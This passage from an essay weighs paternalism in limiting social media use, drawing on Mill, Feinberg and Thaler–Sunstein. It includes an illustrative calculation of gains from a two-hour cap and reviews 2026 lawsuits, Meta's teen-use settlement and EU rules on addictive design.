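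Interference can also correct either a person's means or her ends. Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, uses seat belts as an example. One driver wants above all to arrive alive but doesn't bother to wear a belt, so she has chosen poor means to her own end. Another knows the risk but cares more about feeling unrestrained, so she has a different end. A seat belt law helps the first driver get what she wants but imposes other people's priorities on the second.

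People sometimes freely choose a poor way to get what they want. A user might watch clips to unwind although she knows a bath would relax her more. Feinberg would not interfere with her choice, even though a limit on the app would help her unwind.

### A limit set in the morning

If a user sets a usage limit at breakfast and the app enforces it at 9.20 that evening, the app acts with her earlier consent but against what she wants at that moment.

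If she wrongly thinks she is asking for only one more clip, she is like the man on the bridge, and enforcing the limit is soft paternalism at most. The case is harder if she knows she will watch until eleven. Feinberg thought impulse and tiredness make a choice less voluntary, but he treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and required more of it for dangerous or irreversible choices. One late night is neither, so a fairly impulsive choice may be voluntary enough to respect. The standard should be higher for Colin, whose job is at risk.

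The distinction between means and ends also depends on what she is thinking at 9.20. If she still believes that sleep matters more but feels unable to stop, the limit corrects her means. If she has decided that tonight's clips are worth being tired tomorrow, the limit overrides her current end in favour of the one she held at breakfast.

Mill offers some help in *Principles of Political Economy*, where he discusses people who try to bind themselves permanently. He trusted people's judgment of their own interests when it rested on experience, especially present experience, but not when they made it before having the experience and couldn't reverse it afterwards. By this test, a limit on one evening's use does well if the user has had hundreds of such evenings and can change the limit the next day, but a permanent lock she set on the day she joined does badly.

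A company has a good case for enforcing a user's limit for one night if she chose a strict version knowing that she would later object. It can't use her consent to justify a limit she never set. Feinberg's view does support briefly interrupting any user, since he allowed people to step in for long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

### Some setting has to come first

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that the usual objection to paternalism overlooks how often someone has to influence a choice. A cafeteria manager must put some food at the front of the counter, and people tend to take what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein thought she might as well arrange the food to make customers better off, as long as they could still easily take something else. They called this libertarian paternalism. An app likewise has to start new users with autoplay either on or off.

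A company can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't determine what it should aim at. It could choose the setting that earns the most, the one most users would pick if asked, or the one a public health official thinks is best for them. Only the last is clearly paternalistic. A company that follows the majority needs to know what users want but not what is good for them.

Some defaults are also avoidable. An app could ask each new user whether she wants autoplay and wait for an answer. The wording would still influence her, but she would have made a choice. An app couldn't ask about every weight in a ranking formula, so the argument that some default is unavoidable applies better to the order of a feed than to settings like autoplay.

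The freedom to change a default also matters less if hardly anyone uses it, as happened when Meta let people hide like counts. So neither a regulator that turns autoplay off by default for everyone nor a company that leaves it on can assume that users approve because they haven't changed the setting.

### Whose idea of a wasted evening?

Regulators who set a default for people's own good need some idea of what a good use of free time is, and that idea may reflect the tastes of people like themselves. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that tastes in music, food and art follow social class, and that educated people tend to mistake their own tastes for good judgment. Eighteenth-century moralists worried about young women reading novels, and New York banned pinball from 1942 to 1976.

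A retired judge who reads detective novels until two in the morning may be as tired the next day as a cleaner who watches clips until two, but officials seldom propose a limit on novels. The clips are free, and the cleaner can fit them in between buses. If a regulator counts her viewing as harm and his reading as a hobby, the difference may come from the social status of the activity.

Mill himself ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones, on the grounds that people who know both prefer the intellectual ones. But he didn't think this gave anyone the right to force others to take up pursuits such as reading.

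The objection is serious for any list of worthwhile content, such as the scores that 145 volunteers gave to films in the Quickflix study. It is weaker when people set their own limits, as they did in the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. It is also weaker against rules about features, since a rule against autoplay applies to videos of opera and videos of pranks alike. A regulator could check for class bias by asking whether she would treat a respectable activity the same way if people lost as much sleep to it and as many of them wanted to cut down.

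### Who gains from a two-hour cap

The spread of overuse that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated shows roughly who would gain if an app stopped every adult after two hours a day. Typical overuse can be approximated as 5 minutes a day for the 22% who overuse by less than 10 minutes, 35 for the 46% between 10 minutes and an hour, 80 for the 19% between an hour and 100 minutes, and 120 for the 13% above that. These values give an average of 48 minutes, the same as the researchers' estimate.

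Their model can also put a price on this overuse. At an average of half the $1.09 an hour that temptation is worth, 48 unplanned minutes cost a user about 44 cents a day, and the cost rises with the square of her distance from her plan:

cost per day = 44 cents × (minutes from plan ÷ 48)²

This calculation assumes that the same formula applies when a cap takes away minutes she wanted. The last assumption, which is invented, is that half of each group plans to watch for 60 minutes a day and half for 150. This keeps average use at the 153 minutes recorded in the study. The table shows what each person gains per day.

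| Daily overuse without a cap | Share of people | Gain if she plans 60 minutes | Gain if she plans 150 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 0 | −17 cents |
| 35 minutes | 46% | 0 | 6 cents |
| 80 minutes | 19% | 53 cents | $1.05 |
| 120 minutes | 13% | $2.06 | $2.58 |

Users gain an average of 45 cents a day, and two-thirds of the total gain goes to the 13% who overuse most. The 11% of users who lose are people like Ruth, who plan a long evening and more or less keep to it.

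Ruth would be better off with a default that people can override. Suppose overriding it costs 5 cents' worth of trouble. Everyone in her position overrides it, and so do half the people the cap would have helped. The average gain falls to about 21 cents, but nobody loses more than 5 cents.

These figures again assume that the user's plan reflects what she wants. If her choice at night counts instead, she was already watching for as long as she wanted, so every minute the cap removes is a loss. By the same formula, the strict cap then costs people an average of 76 cents a day. Whether the cap is a benefit or a loss therefore depends on whether the analyst goes by her morning plan or her choice at night, and more data on minutes would not change that. The calculation also ignores other apps, which took up about half of the time that limits freed in the experiment.

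### Children

Mill applied his harm principle only to adults. Children often can't foresee how a habit will harm them, and Feinberg argued that adults should protect a child's chance to choose her own life later. Few people therefore object to limiting a ten-year-old's evening app use as paternalistic. People disagree instead about which adults should decide, and up to what age.

Parents know their own child, but they can't easily act alone. A girl whose parents ban an app may be the only one in her class without it. The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok together had a similar problem. A rule for all children avoids singling one out, but it treats a seventeen-year-old like an eight-year-old. Giving parents the final say also has risks, because hostile parents could cut a gay teenager off from the internet, where he might find most of his support.

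There is also less evidence about children. The phone study included nobody under 18, so the figures in the table don't apply to them. Lawmakers and courts have nevertheless acted mainly on behalf of minors, largely because the objection that people should be free to choose is weakest for them.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. According to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*, the jurors split 10–2 on the negligence questions.

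Jurors used the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta to decide whether the company had been negligent in designing or running Instagram, and whether this was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. The word "addiction" does not appear on the form. The harm was her own depression and anxiety, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. The jurors set damages for her injury, but they didn't measure welfare, since they didn't have to decide whether users in general were worse off or subtract whatever K.G.M. had enjoyed.

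The jury also found that Meta had failed to warn users that Instagram was dangerous to minors, though it should have known about the danger and that users would not realise it. This part of the verdict fits soft paternalism well, because people who don't know about a danger can't freely accept it. But a warning helps only people who can act on it, and in Anderson and Wood's experiment, reading that Instagram was addictive made people feel less in control.

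Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, which can start a lengthy process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar claims are pending. The Korea Times reported that by the end of October, the next two teenagers with test cases had settled or dropped their claims, and Meta had settled with both plaintiffs in another trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant in that trial.

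### Is a feed speech?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied the companies a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content it showed her, and noted that jurors had been told repeatedly to ignore content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Meta replied that the lawsuit improperly bypassed both Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

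Design and content can both contribute to a harm, but critics of such lawsuits doubt that anyone can separate the two. Nobody would stay up late scrolling through bus timetables, and the critics argue that if an endless scroll is harmful only because of the posts in it, punishing the scroll is a way of punishing the posts. Likewise, nobody would lose a month's wages on a slot machine that never paid out, yet British regulators still limit how fast online slot games may spin. A company could estimate how much of the harm is due to design by showing randomly assigned groups the same clips with and without autoplay.

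Ranking is harder to separate from speech than autoplay is, because ranking means choosing what people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own standards. The Court left open what protection a feed has if it responds only to users' behaviour. The ruling on California's SB 976 compared a personalised feed to a mirror and relied on a similar distinction.

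The comparison is doubtful, because someone at the company decides how much a comment counts relative to a like. It could also give companies an odd incentive to promote posts they consider good for people, since they could then claim that their ranking is speech, while ranking purely by engagement would leave them little protection from regulators.

SB 976 and a 2024 New York law both require a parent's consent before a company shows a minor an addictive feed. They define an addictive feed roughly as one that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device. A feed can meet this definition even if no child uses it compulsively, so the laws regulate a technique without measuring its effects. That makes them easier to enforce, but also more likely to restrict feeds that benefit children.

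### Two hours for teenagers

Meta settled the states' main case on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began, and a federal judge signed the agreement the same day. It covers 47 states. New Mexico, Texas and Florida stayed out, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. Meta will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The Korea Times' figure of up to $18 billion covers all of Meta's August settlements with states and territories. Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to change its products.

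Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* calls this a "hard cap", but California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) explains that a parent can lift it. Meta will also block the apps from midnight to six unless a parent objects, and give teenagers the option of a feed that isn't personalised. It will impose compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. These pauses resemble the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested for finding out whether a user wants to go on, so Meta could learn a lot from how many teenagers leave at each one.

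The states alleged that Meta's features drive compulsive use that damages children's mental and physical health. Meta denies wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court in this case decided whether the allegation was true. The agreement does not measure any child's welfare, so a girl who is thriving gets the same two hours as one who is failing at school.

If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit will fall from two hours to one, and the overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The negotiators can't have derived the two-hour limit simply from the point at which use becomes harmful, since that point wouldn't change when TikTok signed an agreement. But a tighter limit makes more sense once rival apps have one too, because teenagers would have fewer other apps to switch to and fewer of their friends would be online without them.

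Florida's attorney general said the payments were "peanuts" compared with the harm. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children, called the agreement a watershed.

### Europe's duty to assess risk

The European Commission starts from a different idea of harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of this law, saying that it had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook in July (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

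Under this approach, a company can be at fault without anyone showing that a particular user is worse off. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission explains how the harm happens by citing research suggesting that rewarding people with new content can lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. But identifying a risk doesn't measure how users are affected, and a company could assess the risk carefully and find that most users are slightly better off with the feature.

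As remedies, the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which questions the legality of the findings. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* notes that the Commission suggested TikTok redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. TikTok rejected the findings as "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

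A rule requiring a break or a switch specifies what a company must build, but a rule to give engagement less weight leaves open what the company should rank posts by instead. If it uses surveys, it will have to choose which answers count. If regulators make that choice for it, they will be deciding what people ought to see, which raises a much more serious free speech objection than regulating autoplay does.

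### An off switch and a price for lost time

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Adults would get the right to switch off four kinds of feature, which The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling without regular stopping points
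- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that imitate a personal relationship

Minors should not get these features at all. Personalised ranking is not one of the four, so a user could turn off autoplay and still see the same clips in the same order.

The proposal would extend consumer law to people who buy nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", like a purchase. A company that provided no switch for a feature would be acting unfairly whether or not the feature had changed anyone's behaviour. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, authorities would no longer have to show that a practice was likely to distort the average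 consumer's decision. Enforcement would be quicker, but only because lawmakers would have already decided which features are harmful.

The Commission's impact assessment comes closest to measuring welfare. It estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The total includes the value of lost time, but also money that people lose to misleading prices and unwanted subscriptions, so it doesn't isolate the harm that feeds do to their users. Before anyone can price a lost hour, someone has to decide which hours people lost and which they spent as they wished. If economists then valued each hour at the person's wage, an hour lost by a judge would count for more than an hour lost by a cleaner.

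In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice tedious and the public blamed the law. Several members of the European Parliament agree. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly consents, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default.

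In the public consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others objected that existing EU law already covers these harms, as EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports. The proposal could also limit adults' freedom to read and watch without identifying themselves. It doesn't require companies to verify ages, but its rules for minors apply if a company can be reasonably certain that minors use its service. National Law Review expects companies to choose between checking ages, building separate versions and giving everyone a design that is safe for children. Age checks would involve collecting more personal data, and a single design would apply the children's rules to adults.

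The Commission decided against switching the features off by default for everyone, partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Four months earlier, it had told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The Digital Services Act deals with the risks of a few very large platforms, while the new law would also apply to small companies. The two positions are therefore compatible, although the concern about consumers' experience applies to Instagram too.

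Among people in the consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in to such features. That figure covers only supporters of EU action, so it doesn't show what most Europeans would choose. The Commission could give a random sample of adults a month with autoplay and a month without it, then ask which setting they would want as the default. It could adopt the majority's choice without deciding how people should spend their time, though the minority would still have to find the setting and change it.
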